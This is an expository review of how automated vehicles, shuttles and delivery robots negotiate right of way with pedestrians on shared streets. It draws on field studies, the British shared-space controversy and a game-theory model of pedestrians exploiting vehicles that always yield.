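# Automated Vehicles in Shared Streets: Social Norms, Communication and Public Acceptance

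## Shared streets, social norms and automated vehicles

An automated vehicle uses software to drive its route, with or without a person on board to supervise. A robotaxi is an automated vehicle that carries paying passengers with no driver inside. Robotaxis now operate in ordinary traffic in more than ten cities, so people who never ride in one still encounter them while walking, cycling or driving. Signals and road markings determine who goes first in most of these encounters, but in the rest nothing on the road does.

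A pedestrian may want to cross a street mid-block, where there is no crossing, signal or stop line, just as a robotaxi arrives. She can step out in front of the car, cross just behind it, or wait. The car can slow down or continue. If both hold back, both are delayed, and if neither does, the car may hit her. She might look to a human driver for a nod or a wave, but with a robotaxi she has only the car's movement and any lights or text on its bodywork to guide her.

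*Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) cites studies in which 60–65% of pedestrians at unmarked crossing points did not wait for an approaching human-driven vehicle to pass. The driver therefore often has to yield (slow, stop or change path so that another road user can go first), and in a robotaxi the software has to do this instead.

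How pedestrians and vehicles can be expected to behave towards each other depends on traffic law, street layout and social norms. Traffic law sets who must give way and how fast anyone may drive. The street's kerbs, width, paving and crossings make some movements easy and others awkward, regardless of the law. Social norms are informal rules that people expect one another to follow and disapprove of breaking. For example, a driver stuck in a queue lets someone walk through the gap ahead, and that person doesn't dawdle.

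Law and behaviour can differ on shared streets, as in central Auckland. New Zealand's 2004 road user rule requires drivers in a "shared zone" to give way to people on foot, who in turn should not impede traffic. The traffic engineer Bruno Royce (2017) reviewed the city centre's shared streets for the local transport authority in *Pedestrianised ‘Shared Spaces’ Auckland CBD* and counted how often drivers gave way. They did so in 63% of cases on the western part of Fort Street, but less than half the time elsewhere, with rates of 28% on Elliott Street and 35–44% on the other streets.

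Drivers' speeds also matched neither the legal limit, which was 50 km/h on most of the streets, nor the 10 km/h recommended by the city's own design code. Royce found that 85% of vehicles stayed below a speed that ranged from 20 to 26 km/h, depending on the street. No signs gave this speed, so drivers judged it from the paving, the width of the street and the people in front of them. An automated vehicle that followed only the legal text could drive at 50 km/h and would have to stop for everybody, which is not how anyone else on Elliott Street behaves. Governments can rewrite traffic rules for automated vehicles, but they cannot change other street users' habits in the same way.

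### Shared space with human drivers

The Auckland streets are shared spaces, meaning they have no kerbs, lane markings or signals to separate pedestrians from vehicles. People rely more on social norms there than on a conventional road, which is why researchers interested in automated vehicles repeatedly study these streets. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (Wang, Worrall and Hespanhol, 2024) argues that automated vehicles will have to adapt to those norms before people there find them socially acceptable.

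Shared space has no agreed definition, as Moody and Melia point out in *Shared space*, a critical review of British policy. The British government's 2011 guidance defined it by its aim of making walking easier and more comfortable by reducing the dominance of motor vehicles. Under that definition, it is unclear whether a redesigned street that makes walking worse is still a shared space. Moody and Melia avoid this problem by using only physical features to define the term, so a street counts whether or not the design works.

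Hans Monderman, a Dutch traffic engineer, pioneered the approach in the province of Friesland. He wanted to reduce accidents and congestion, on the theory that drivers who are unsure who has priority will slow down and look. His best-known scheme, the Laweiplein in the town of Drachten, handles about 22,000 vehicle movements a day. The Dutch towns that first tried the approach also had plenty of separate routes for walking and cycling. Moody and Melia write that British advocates left these routes out of their version and added new promises about health, street life and getting people out of their cars.

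Some shared streets with human drivers have had good results. *Safety Performance Study of Shared Pedestrian and Vehicle Space in New Zealand* (Karndacharuk, Wilson and Dunn, 2014) compared video of an Auckland street from 2010, before its conversion, with video from 2011 and 2012. According to Hulse's account of the study, vehicles had priority in 91% of encounters before the redesign. Afterwards, pedestrians had priority in 52% of encounters in one year and 53% in the next. This was a large shift, but pedestrians still had priority in only about half of encounters. The researchers also concluded that such a design needs traffic calming to keep speeds down, especially outside peak hours.

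Hulse describes similar findings from two British sites. After a London street became a shared space, pedestrians accepted smaller gaps in traffic, though none shorter than three seconds, and crossed more slowly, which suggests growing confidence. In a station car park in Leeds, drivers gave pedestrians priority 65% of the time, and pedestrians used hand gestures in 17% of encounters. On ordinary roads, only about 3–4% of pedestrians make such explicit signals.

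Elwick Square in Ashford, Kent, opened in 2008 on the site of an old ring road. It won national awards, and its level granite surface carries about 11,000 vehicles a day. In early 2011 Moody and Melia filmed 179 pedestrian crossings of the square. In 56% of them the pedestrian kept to the edge, usually taking a longer route via the informal "courtesy crossings". When a pedestrian's path conflicted with a vehicle's, the pedestrian gave way at first in 72% of cases. Some drivers then stopped to let the pedestrian go, but in 52% of conflicts the pedestrian waited until the traffic had gone. People ran in 17% of all crossings.

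In the interviews, 80% of the 124 people who could compare the two layouts said they had felt safer in the old one, with its kerbs, guardrails and traffic lights. Among women, 91% reported anxiety about sharing the square with traffic, compared with 58% of men. The old road had been gone for three years, so people may have remembered it as safer than it had felt at the time. But the film is consistent with their answers, because it shows pedestrians taking longer routes, which people who feel safe do not usually do.

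Traffic volume probably explains part of the difference between Auckland and Ashford. The Auckland streets that Royce reviewed each carried fewer than 5,000 vehicles a day, less than half of Ashford's traffic. The consultancy MVA, which studied ten British sites for the government, found that drivers gave way less often where there were more vehicles and more often where there were more pedestrians. But volume cannot be the whole explanation, because drivers yielded most on the busiest of Royce's streets, the western part of Fort Street. That stretch was also crowded with pedestrians, and its cars were often crawling in a queue. Removing the kerbs seems to make priority negotiable, and who tends to get it then depends on vehicle speed and the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. A vehicle's designers therefore cannot infer the local norm from the paving.

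### The objection from disabled people, and the British pause

This negotiation requires pedestrians and drivers to see each other. In PoliticsHome's *Town centres to become no-go area for people with sight loss*, the charity Guide Dogs objected that shared surfaces rely on courtesy, which depends on eye contact between pedestrian and driver. Blind people cannot take part in this, and without a kerb for their cane or guide dog to find, they also cannot easily tell where the pavement ends.

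*Accidents by Design*, a 2015 report by the Conservative peer Chris Holmes, found that 63% of respondents had had a bad experience of shared space and 35% actively avoided it. These figures come from an online survey with 852 responses, according to Road Safety GB's *Shared spaces cause ‘confusion, chaos and catastrophe’* (2015). People who answer an online survey about a public controversy are not a random sample, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole population. The objection to shared space doesn't really depend on them, though, because a favourable average does not help people who cannot use the high street, even if they are a small group. Disabled people also differ in the street design they want. In the MVA research, visually impaired people preferred raised kerbs, while people with other disabilities preferred a flat surface.

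The campaign succeeded in the summer of 2018, when the government recommended that councils pause shared space schemes with a level surface and temporarily withdrew its 2011 guidance. Highways Magazine reported that 48 other organisations had backed the petition of the National Federation of the Blind of the UK. In a letter that September, two ministers, Malthouse and Ghani (2018), explained that the pause covered only schemes still at the design stage, not those that had reached a planning application. The Department for Transport later added that its focus was on places with many people and vehicles, such as high streets and town centres.

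In July 2025, the junior transport minister Simon Lightwood (2025) told Parliament in the written answer *Shared Spaces* that the pause was "still the position" and that changes to existing schemes were a matter for councils, within their duties under equality law. Active Travel England's *About shared spaces*, current official advice, treats the design as potentially suitable for new residential streets that serve a few properties and have no through traffic. According to CIHT's *Department for Transport set to Update Manual for Streets* (2026), a notice from the British highway engineers' professional body, the department was still reviewing the revised national manual in January 2026, and designers should meanwhile keep using the 2007 and 2010 versions. Moody and Melia had criticised the 2010 version for dropping the earlier advice to keep shared space to streets with little traffic. The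 manual in force therefore sets no such limit, although ministers are asking councils to pause schemes on the busier streets that the limit would have excluded.

Automated vehicles also have difficulty communicating with blind pedestrians, who cannot see a light or text on the car, just as they cannot see a driver's nod.

### Automated vehicles on the streets in late 2026

Human drivers are no longer the only drivers on these streets. The largest body of published evidence on robotaxis comes from Waymo, which Alphabet owns. In July 2026, anyone could hail a Waymo car through an app in more than ten cities, and the company was planning to open in London, Munich and Singapore. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported more than half a million rides a week.

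By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles with no human driver. Across Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of fault. They were in 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

Automated shuttles, small buses that follow short fixed routes at low speed, came earlier. European projects such as CityMobil2 ran them in the 2010s, sometimes on streets shared with pedestrians, and much of the older research is about them. *From Passersby to Placemaking* (Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a pedestrian street in Sydney that passenger pods, including a university's test vehicles, still use occasionally. Delivery robots, which carry food and parcels at roughly walking pace, mostly keep to the pavement,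 where pedestrians expect no vehicles.

Waymo's crash record is impressive, but it is much less informative about who gives way than about whether people get hurt. Someone who waits a long time for a robotaxi to move, or takes another street to avoid it, is not counted in injury figures. Critics of shared space made the same point years ago, when they asked whether some schemes had cut accidents partly by intimidating pedestrians. There is no sign that this has happened with Waymo, and a 93% reduction would be a lot for intimidation to explain. But researchers need other kinds of evidence to learn how people behave and feel around these vehicles.

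### How researchers study these encounters

They have mostly used four methods: surveys, virtual reality, hidden-driver studies and field recordings.

Surveys are cheap, can reach many people, and are the most direct way to find out what people believe. They include opinion polls on acceptance, meaning willingness to have automated vehicles on one's streets. However, respondents are often imagining a vehicle they have never encountered, and their answers can be inconsistent. In a British survey from 2018, Hulse and co-workers found that people rated pedestrians as safer around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones. In Hulse's later survey of 267 people, respondents did not think pedestrians were any less vulnerable around automated vehicles. Neither result shows whether the same people would step off the kerb.

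Virtual reality gets closer to the act of crossing. Participants wearing headsets stand at a simulated roadside while researchers set the approaching car's speed and the gap in front of it. This lets researchers test two-second gaps, which would be unethical with a real car. In a Dutch experiment that Hulse reviews, most participants refused a two-second gap whatever kind of vehicle was coming. With a four-second gap and a slow car, more than half crossed in front of the human-driven vehicle and most waited for the automated one, but vehicle type had no statistically significant effect. Gap size, speed and the kind of crossing point predicted whether participants crossed.

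Controlling the scene helps only if the researcher designs it well. A Canadian experiment seemed to show that people preferred dealing with automated vehicles. However, Hulse noticed that participants had been told they had priority over the automated vehicle but had to cross without priority in the human-driven scene, so they may simply have preferred having the right of way. Samples also tend to be small (Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues had 25 participants), and participants wearing headsets know that the car cannot hurt them.

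In a hidden-driver study, a concealed person drives a real car that looks driverless, sometimes while disguised as the seat. Passers-by don't know they are in an experiment, so their surprise is real. Wang, Worrall and Hespanhol's review of these studies describes people photographing, testing and avoiding the car, and in one study some deliberately blocked its way or swore at it. Comparing reactions to the car with and without a visible driver isolates the effect of the seemingly empty seat, but it cannot show how people respond to the way software drives, because a person is driving.

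Field recordings capture unstaged behaviour, including incidents that questionnaires would miss. In Sydney, Wang and colleagues analysed about 5.6 hours of video from a small electric car that a person drove through three shared areas at around 7.6 km/h, on 52 drives over 14 months. They logged 304 interactions, roughly one a minute. Pedestrians changed their path in 36% of them and stared at the car in 42%. In one case, the car waited for two and a half minutes behind a wheelchair user and two helpers who had not noticed it, until an elderly woman walking past asked them to make room.

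Still, results from video depend on how researchers count what they see. The Sydney team logged an interaction only when a pedestrian reacted, so their percentages are shares of reactions and exclude everyone who ignored the car. The effect is starker in Ashford, where MVA's researchers and Moody and Melia both filmed Elwick Square. MVA reported that 100% of pedestrians followed their "desire lines", the routes they would naturally choose, while Moody and Melia found that most people made detours. MVA watched 30 movements and then drew the desire lines from where people had walked, whereas Moody and Melia fixed their zones before filming began.

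Recordings also provide weak evidence about causes, since weather, crowds and traffic all change along with the vehicle. They become outdated as people get used to automated vehicles. Hulse observed 330 pedestrians, joggers and cyclists encountering real automated pods in a London shared space, which was rare and valuable evidence at the time. But the pods were trial shuttles, and probably new to most people who met them. A resident of Phoenix or San Francisco may pass several robotaxis on the way to work, and has had years to learn how they behave.

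## How people settle who goes first, and what changes without a driver

A Phoenix resident learning to deal with robotaxis already knows how to deal with human drivers, a skill that is easy to overlook because people use it so quickly. *Road user interactions in a shared space setting* (Uttley, Lee and colleagues, 2020) timed 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers in the Leeds station car park and found that they lasted 7.9 seconds on average. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) recorded 701 encounters at six crossing points on ordinary roads in Leeds, Athens and Munich. In both studies, one observer watched the pedestrian while another watched the driver, which makes it possible to follow an encounter from the first look until the two pass.

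### An ordinary encounter, step by step

Pedestrians begin by looking for traffic. On ordinary roads, 89% of them looked towards the approaching vehicle, compared with 65% in the car park. Drivers also look out for pedestrians. Observers could see the heads of 52 drivers in the car park, and 42 of those drivers turned their heads towards the pedestrian.

She then judges whether she has time to cross. Researchers call this decision gap acceptance and measure the gap in seconds or metres. The unit matters because a car 20 metres away arrives in 4.8 seconds at 15 km/h but in 2.4 seconds at 30 km/h. Just after about 140 pedestrians had crossed a junction, Lee and colleagues asked them what information they had used. In Leeds and Athens, people named things about the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, much more often than anything the driver did. About half said they had used no information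 from the driver. People may not notice everything that influences them, but these answers fit what the observers saw.

Next, someone changes speed or direction. At the Leeds junction, where drivers had priority, 85% of pedestrians slowed or stopped before crossing, while 30% of drivers slowed for them and only 7% stopped. At a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians had priority, 73% of drivers slowed and 55% stopped. Even there, 66% of pedestrians slowed or stopped before stepping out, so legal priority evidently isn't enough to persuade most people to walk in front of a car that might not stop.

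Drivers often yield by slowing down without stopping. This gives the pedestrian more time and suggests that the driver has seen her. It is a form of implicit communication, in which road users infer what others will do from their speed, position and path. Pedestrians do this too, and most of the 14 people questioned in Munich said they had stepped forward to show that they wanted to cross.

Pedestrians and drivers use hand gestures only occasionally. On the ordinary roads, Lee and colleagues saw about 6% of pedestrians gesture. The figure was 4% at each of the three junctions, and a little over 10% at the zebra crossing and at a traffic island in Munich. About 4% of drivers gestured, two drivers flashed their lights, and nobody used the horn. In the Leeds car park, 17% of pedestrians and 12% of drivers gestured.

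The two teams used the same recording method, so the difference is probably real, though 17% of 66 encounters is only 11 people. It is also plausible, because cars in the car park rarely went faster than 25 km/h, so people had time to gesture and could see each other through the windscreen. They also had more to work out, because no rule or marking determined who should go first. Lee and colleagues suggest that gestures matter most when both sides have stopped and neither knows who should move.

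Then one of them passes, sometimes thanking the other. Most of the hand gestures in the car park were either a thank-you or a signal for the other person to go. Thanks come too late to affect that crossing, but they acknowledge that someone gave way, which may make people more willing to do it again.

The evidence suggests that eye contact between pedestrians and drivers matters less than is commonly assumed. Official advice in California and Arizona has told pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers. Lee and colleagues stopped trying to record it during their pilot study because observers could not tell when it had happened. Only 27% of the pedestrians they questioned said they had used it to signal that they intended to cross. In *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, Dey and Terken (2017) also concluded from video of busy traffic that eye contact plays no major role and that the way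 vehicles move matters more.

Looking still had some effect on drivers in the car park. When the pedestrian did not look towards the driver, 15 of 23 drivers slowed down without stopping. When the pedestrian did look, only 12 of 43 drivers slowed without stopping, and the rest were split almost evenly between carrying on and stopping completely. Drivers who cannot tell whether a pedestrian has noticed the car seem to compromise by slowing down. Looking made no measurable difference to who went first, but group size did. Of the 48 pedestrians on their own, 13 let the car go first, while none of the 18 groups did.

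These findings slightly change Guide Dogs' objection to shared space. Eye contact probably matters less than the charity suggested, but a blind pedestrian cannot see a car slowing down either.

### What Nissan's researchers tried to put into software

A human driver does all this without having to describe it, but the designers of an automated vehicle must describe it or get it into the software some other way. Nissan hired social scientists to help in the 2010s, and *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, 2016) describes the work. The team filmed intersections, travelled with people as they drove and walked, and then watched the recordings with them. Nissan wanted its cars to fit into traffic without driving aggressively or giving way to everyone.

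Four-way stops were particularly useful to study. At these American intersections, every driver must stop, then go in order of arrival. If two arrive together, the one on the right goes first. But drivers stop at different distances from the line, and some never fully stop, so it is often unclear who arrived first. Pedestrians add to the confusion. In one of the team's recordings, a woman holds her partner back and waves a driver on, but the driver waves the couple on instead, and they cross.

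The researchers also described a habit they called piggybacking. Suppose a red car is crossing the intersection and blocking a blue car, whose turn is next. A yellow car that arrived after the blue one can cross alongside the red car without delaying anyone. This breaks the official order, but other drivers accept it because it keeps traffic moving. Nissan's engineers were keen to program this behavior and could see how, because their software already tracked the order of arrival and whether the path ahead was clear.

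Other observations were much harder to use. In one example, two women step off the kerb, stop, and point while they work out where to go. The waiting driver realises they aren't crossing and drives on. In another, a woman steps into the road behind a parked car. Software that tracked her only as a moving object might treat her as a hazard, but a person can see she is walking round to the driver's door.

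The engineers wanted diagrams that listed each state a person could be in, such as "waiting" or "crossing", and the cues that marked a change between them. The social scientists found these diagrams very difficult to draw. A diagram can show a person's posture and direction of gaze, but the driver in the first example also had to see that the two women were together and discussing their route. So engineers tended to find such observations interesting and then set them aside.

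This problem came from writing rules by hand and may not be permanent. Software trained on enough recorded traffic could learn that people who walk round a parked car usually get into it, without anyone defining what "getting into a car" looks like. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin acknowledged that machine learning might make the engineering easier, but they did not think it amounted to judgement. The person in the road, however, needs the car only to behave as though somebody had understood the scene.

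### What people do around an unusual vehicle

In the Sydney campus study by Wang and colleagues, pedestrians did much of the adjusting when a small, slow vehicle entered their space. They changed their path in more than a third of the interactions. In another 13%, people standing nearby moved out of the way, and in 7% pedestrians stopped to let the car go first.

In 25 interactions, or 8%, a pedestrian warned a companion that the car was coming. Twice, someone directed traffic for it. One was the elderly woman who cleared a path past the wheelchair user and two helpers. The other was a man playing a ball game with five other people. He crossed his hands in front of his chest to stop the game, got everyone to leave a gap, and waved the car through.

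The car in this study had a human driver, who could steer around people and judge how close to get. Some pedestrians smiled at the driver, four interactions involved clear communication with the driver, and one person handed over free baked goods. The study therefore cannot show how pedestrians would respond to an empty vehicle. It is more useful as a baseline, showing that people on foot readily make room for a small, unusual car even when a person is driving it.

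The baseline is unusual because the car looked like a golf cart covered in sensors, and the driver avoided using the horn or communicating with pedestrians where possible. Most of the pedestrians were probably students and staff on a peaceful campus. In 29 interactions, pedestrians looking at their phones noticed the car late, and most of them then moved abruptly. Using the horn more might have made people move sooner, but it would also have made the place less pleasant to walk in.

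### Three shuttle trials in Denmark

*Automated shuttles and 'negotiation in motion'* (Villadsen, Lanng and Hougaard, 2023) brings together three Danish trials, run between 2018 and 2021, in which software did most of the driving. One shuttle ran along a hospital lobby at walking pace. Three served a university campus, where they shared the road with cars, bicycles and pedestrians, and two used a suburban path in Aalborg previously closed to motor vehicles. Every shuttle followed a fixed route with a steward on board, who could take over with a joystick. The researchers combined observation, video and the stewards' logs with more than 200 short interviews.

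The most common problem was that the shuttles stopped when people saw no reason for them to. Each shuttle braked if an unexpected person or object entered its safety zone, which grew or shrank with its speed. In the hospital, patients queuing at a hatch stood slightly over the line that marked the shuttle's lane. The shuttle had enough room to pass, but it stopped several metres away and stayed there. The steward rang a bell, but the patients did not seem to realise that they had caused it to stop.

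Cyclists had similar trouble on the Aalborg path. When they overtook the slow shuttle and pulled in less than three metres ahead of it, it braked hard. A human driver would have seen that the cyclist was going faster and the gap was about to grow. On the campus, a pedestrian at the side of the road noticed the shuttle slow down and was told by gesture to keep away. The pedestrian thought this was the wrong way round: "Ordinary cars just bet that no one jumps out in front of them."

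People also found it hard to tell what the shuttles would do next. A motorist on the campus complained that the indicator came on only when the shuttle reached the turn. In Aalborg all the stops were on one side of the path, so northbound shuttles had to cut across it, and cyclists tried to squeeze between the shuttle and the stop. Sometimes a person paused near a shuttle to see what it would do, and the shuttle stopped because the person was there. A steward described this as everyone "holding back for each other".

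People found the shuttles unpredictable even though they ran on a fixed route with a fixed stopping rule. Villadsen and colleagues argue that this was because people expected the shuttles to respond as other road users do. Someone who steps aside for a vehicle expects the driver to go. If the vehicle stays put, its behaviour is baffling, even if it has followed its program exactly.

With practice, people did learn how the shuttles behaved. Regular cyclists in Aalborg rode well past the shuttle before pulling in. Contractors who often visited the campus drove less aggressively around the shuttles because they knew that stopping one meant a long wait. Other people learned that they could walk straight out in front of a shuttle, and a few did it for fun. In the hospital, a steward complained that nurses passed too close and forgot that passengers could fall when the shuttle braked.

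People learned to deal with the shuttles more easily where there was more space. On a wide part of the Aalborg path, designed as shared space, the researchers saw fewer problems with overtaking cyclists than on a narrower stretch with a separate pavement. People on the campus were more annoyed by the shuttles when driving than when walking or cycling, probably because a car had less room to get past. Removing kerbs and lanes may therefore help people cope with a clumsy vehicle, provided the street is wide enough for them to go round it.

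The stewards dealt with much of what remained. On the campus, they switched to manual control because of an obstacle at least 1,718 times in 1,740 hours of operation, or about once an hour. Most of these obstacles were badly parked cars and temporary road works, so the figure is not a count of failed negotiations. Stewards seldom took over to get round a pedestrian, because switching took so long that the person had usually moved on.

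Stewards also intervened for more social reasons. They held a shuttle at its stop until a cyclist had gone by, or took over because the drivers behind were losing patience. One steward took manual control to overtake an old man with a walking frame, so as not to pressure him. The software had no way of taking his feelings into account.

### Stepping aside in Sion

In the Swiss town of Sion, the public bus operator ran automated shuttles through narrow old streets with an attendant on board. In *Stopping Aside*, Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023) analysed eight hours of video from 2016 and 2017. They found 35 moments when a pedestrian stopped walking, moved to the side and turned towards the shuttle to let it pass, and studied 18 of them closely.

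The narrowest street on the route is 2.40 metres wide and the shuttle is 2.11 metres wide, leaving about 15 centimetres on each side. In one recording, a man is about to enter this street when he sees the shuttle inside, so he waits behind the corner. A woman is walking out of the street ahead of the shuttle and apparently does not know it is behind her. She looks at the man, who is standing still for no obvious reason, then glances over her shoulder and sees the shuttle. His waiting alerts her to it without any speech or gesture.

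Groups did the same thing together. A family of six was walking down one of the slightly wider streets when the shuttle turned into it from the other end. All six had lined up against the wall within 7.5 seconds of appearing on camera. One boy then flattened himself against it with his arms stretched out, as if the shuttle were about to crush him, and the passengers laughed.

Software drove the shuttle, but as it passed people who had stepped aside, the attendant on board would thank them with a nod, a smile or a raised hand. The video cannot show how often this happened overall, because an acknowledgement from the attendant was one of the criteria for choosing cases to study closely.

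The attendants also handled disagreements. *On the Road with an Autonomous Passenger Shuttle* (Eden, Nanchen and colleagues, 2017) describes a car that tried to overtake a shuttle that was turning left near a blind spot. The attendant looked at the driver and signalled for him to stop. The driver argued, so the attendant repeated the signal with bigger gestures and spoke aloud, and the driver waited. Once the shuttle had made the turn, the attendant waved him past. The software steered the shuttle throughout, but it had no way to signal another driver to wait.

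More than half of the local people Eden and colleagues interviewed said they avoided the shuttle or were extremely careful near it, and many wanted it to have clearer signals or a display. Some could not interpret its movements, while others feared the technology might fail. A pedestrian who presses herself against a wall may therefore be polite, curious or worried, and researchers cannot tell which from the video alone.

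Mlynář and colleagues point out that people also step aside for cars, bicycles and wheelbarrows, and probably did so long before there were motor vehicles. They do not claim that people stepped aside for the shuttle because it was automated. The recordings show what a vehicle has to recognise on a narrow street, but not whether people have to do more to accommodate an automated vehicle than a delivery van.

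### The hidden work of making room

Delivery robots are a clearer example, because they usually travel with nobody beside them. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) followed Starship's robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton and recorded about 12 hours of video. The robots are knee-high, weigh about 35 kilograms and carry groceries or coffee along the pavement.

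Pelikan and colleagues found that people who met such robots usually made a small adjustment and carried on. Two people walking side by side went into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Someone caught between a robot and another post turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. This was far more common than the rescues and attacks that news stories tend to feature, although one passer-by did press the button at a pedestrian crossing for a robot, and another grabbed a robot's antenna.

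People who worked on the street had to do more. A restaurant worker was taking a delivery through an open hatch and was about to put a traffic cone beside it when a robot approached. He pulled his trolley in, waited while the robot turned one way and then the other, pulled the trolley in further, and then went back to his cones. Making room took about ten seconds, and the robot's customer would not have known about it.

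A window cleaner also stopped work and moved aside. A person given room would normally hurry through, but the robot slowed down. The cleaner said "Come on, then," told it to hurry up and gave it a little kick. The full recording shows that the cleaner had already made way for the robot and was waiting for it to pass, but a tally of attacks on robots might count the kick as abuse.

Pelikan and colleagues call these adjustments accommodation work. They claim that an "autonomous" delivery depends partly on the people along its route, who create the space it needs and get no credit. The work is hidden because each adjustment is tiny and the company's records would show only that the robot arrived. The Danish stewards and the Swiss attendants were paid for similar work.

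They also argue that accommodating robots does not imply accepting them. The restaurant worker moved his trolley because a robot was in front of him, and nobody had asked whether he wanted it there. People may let robots through only because moving over is quicker than objecting, even though their lack of complaint can look like welcome.

The study reports no counts, so it cannot show how much accommodation the average delivery requires. The researchers chose fragments of their recordings to illustrate a pattern. They also did not study the staff who monitor the robots remotely, who may do much of the work that makes the robots look autonomous. The case for hidden work rests on how clearly the recordings show it and on how ordinary the incidents are, since most resemble what happens when people share a pavement with a large pushchair.

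### Were these just early machines?

Villadsen and colleagues thought immature technology was not enough to explain why people had to work around the shuttles and delivery robots, although the shuttles were slow prototypes and the robots are simple machines compared with a robotaxi. In their view, the shuttles mostly handled physical space well, within their permitted conditions, but could not handle the social side of traffic. The hospital shuttle had no trouble detecting the queuing patients, so it would still have stopped with a better sensor.

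Robotaxis show that much of the trouble came from immature technology. The campus shuttles could not leave their approved line, so when a badly parked car blocked it, the steward had to take over with a joystick. Robotaxis carry passengers every day without a steward on streets full of badly parked cars, where they have to steer around obstacles, change lanes and keep up with other traffic. Ride counts do not show how often remote staff help them, but a vehicle that needed someone on board to take the controls every hour could not do this job. The 1,718 takeovers therefore show what one kind of shuttle could do in 2021 and are weak evidence of any lasting limit.

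The same probably applies to many of the needless stops. A braking rule based on distance treats a cyclist who is pulling away like one who is about to be run over. Software that predicts where the cyclist will be in two seconds can tell them apart. Villadsen and colleagues would reply that statistical prediction is not enough, because a road user also has to negotiate as the situation changes. But prediction and negotiation may not be so different. A car that edges forward, detects that a pedestrian has stopped, and then goes is negotiating, at least as far as the pedestrian can tell. New recordings are needed to show how well robotaxis do this in a crowded street without kerbs, since the shuttle and delivery-robot studies observed different machines.

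However well it drives, a robotaxi lacks an attendant like the Sion shuttle's, who could nod, wave and argue. This may seldom matter on ordinary roads, since only about one pedestrian in 17 gestures. It could matter more in car parks and shared spaces, where gestures are more common, and in standoffs, where movement has already failed to settle who goes first. Mlynář and colleagues ask who will thank the pedestrian if nobody is on board. People who are never thanked may eventually become less willing to step aside.

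The argument about hidden work also needs a comparison with human-driven vehicles, which these studies lack. Pedestrians in Sydney changed course for a car with a human driver, and people in Sion would presumably have stepped aside for a van. Making room is a normal part of using a street, but the window cleaner seemed bothered that the robot did not respond as a person would have.

Researchers could test this by filming robotaxis and human-driven cars on the same street, and counting how often each makes a pedestrian change course, how often each gives way, and how long everybody waits. If robotaxis give way about as much as human drivers do, stepping aside for one is ordinary courtesy. If pedestrians do noticeably more of the adjusting, they are still doing the hidden work despite the better technology. Robotaxis might also wait so often that pedestrians hardly need to adjust at all.

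## Bargaining with a vehicle that always gives way

If robotaxis always waited for pedestrians, pedestrians would have little reason to wait for them. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) worked out where this could lead using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

### Crossing the street as a game of chicken

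In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, they crash, which is worse for both than losing. Crossing in front of a car is similar, because the pedestrian and the driver would each like to go first but would rather wait than collide.

Pedestrians usually give way to drivers today. Millard-Ball observes that they do so even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision. Lee and colleagues saw the same caution at the zebra crossing in Munich. Almost any driver would brake for someone in the road, but a few are drunk or distracted and might not. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball describing the pedestrian's calculation as "what are the odds of survival?"

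Pedestrians cannot tell dangerous drivers from careful ones, so they wait for both. Careful drivers therefore get through town faster than they would if pedestrians knew they were careful.

Automated vehicles lose the advantage that human drivers have over pedestrians, because software does not get drunk or distracted by a phone, and its makers have strong legal reasons to make it stop. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, reported that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles, which would push them to avoid any contact with pedestrians. A pedestrian who knows this can step out whenever she likes. Millard-Ball compared riding in such a vehicle to driving through a crowd of small, unsupervised children.

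This prediction came from a model, and Millard-Ball had not tested it himself. He said in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* that he wanted to step in front of an automated vehicle but always saw them "a bit too late".

### The argument in numbers

A small example makes the logic easier to check. The numbers are only an illustration.

A pedestrian and a vehicle are about to reach the same spot at the same moment. Each either yields or goes, without information about what the other will do. If both yield, each loses 1 second. If only one yields, that one loses 2 seconds and the other loses nothing. If both go, they collide, and each loses C seconds, where C is the delay each would accept to avoid the collision. The table gives the losses in seconds, with the pedestrian's first.

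| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian yields** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Pedestrian goes** | 0, 2 | C, C |

Suppose the vehicle goes with probability p. If the pedestrian also goes, her expected loss is pC. If she yields, it is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The two are equal when p = 1/(C − 1). She should yield if p is higher than this and go if it is lower.

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. When C is more than 2, this game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side always goes and the other always yields. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each side chooses at random, going with probability 1/(C − 1). If C is 3, each goes half the time and they collide in a quarter of encounters. If C is 100, each goes once in 99 encounters and they collide about once in 9,800.

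The formula also implies that a very small risk is enough to keep a pedestrian on the kerb. If she would give up a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) to avoid being hit, she should wait whenever the chance that the car won't stop is above roughly one in a million. Even a small number of drunk drivers can therefore affect how everyone crosses the road.

If the vehicle always yields, p is zero. The pedestrian loses nothing by going and loses a second by waiting. Going is her best reply however much she fears a collision, because no collision will happen. The vehicle loses 2 seconds every time. Better brakes and sensors do not help it, and might make things worse by making her more confident that it will stop.

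This matters more when there are more pedestrians. The delay is minor if someone steps out every 30 seconds, but the vehicle never moves if someone steps out every 2 seconds. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) discusses this as the freezing robot problem, in which a very cautious vehicle makes no progress because it yields to everyone. A vehicle can also freeze when nobody is taking advantage of it, as happened when patients unknowingly blocked the Danish hospital shuttle.

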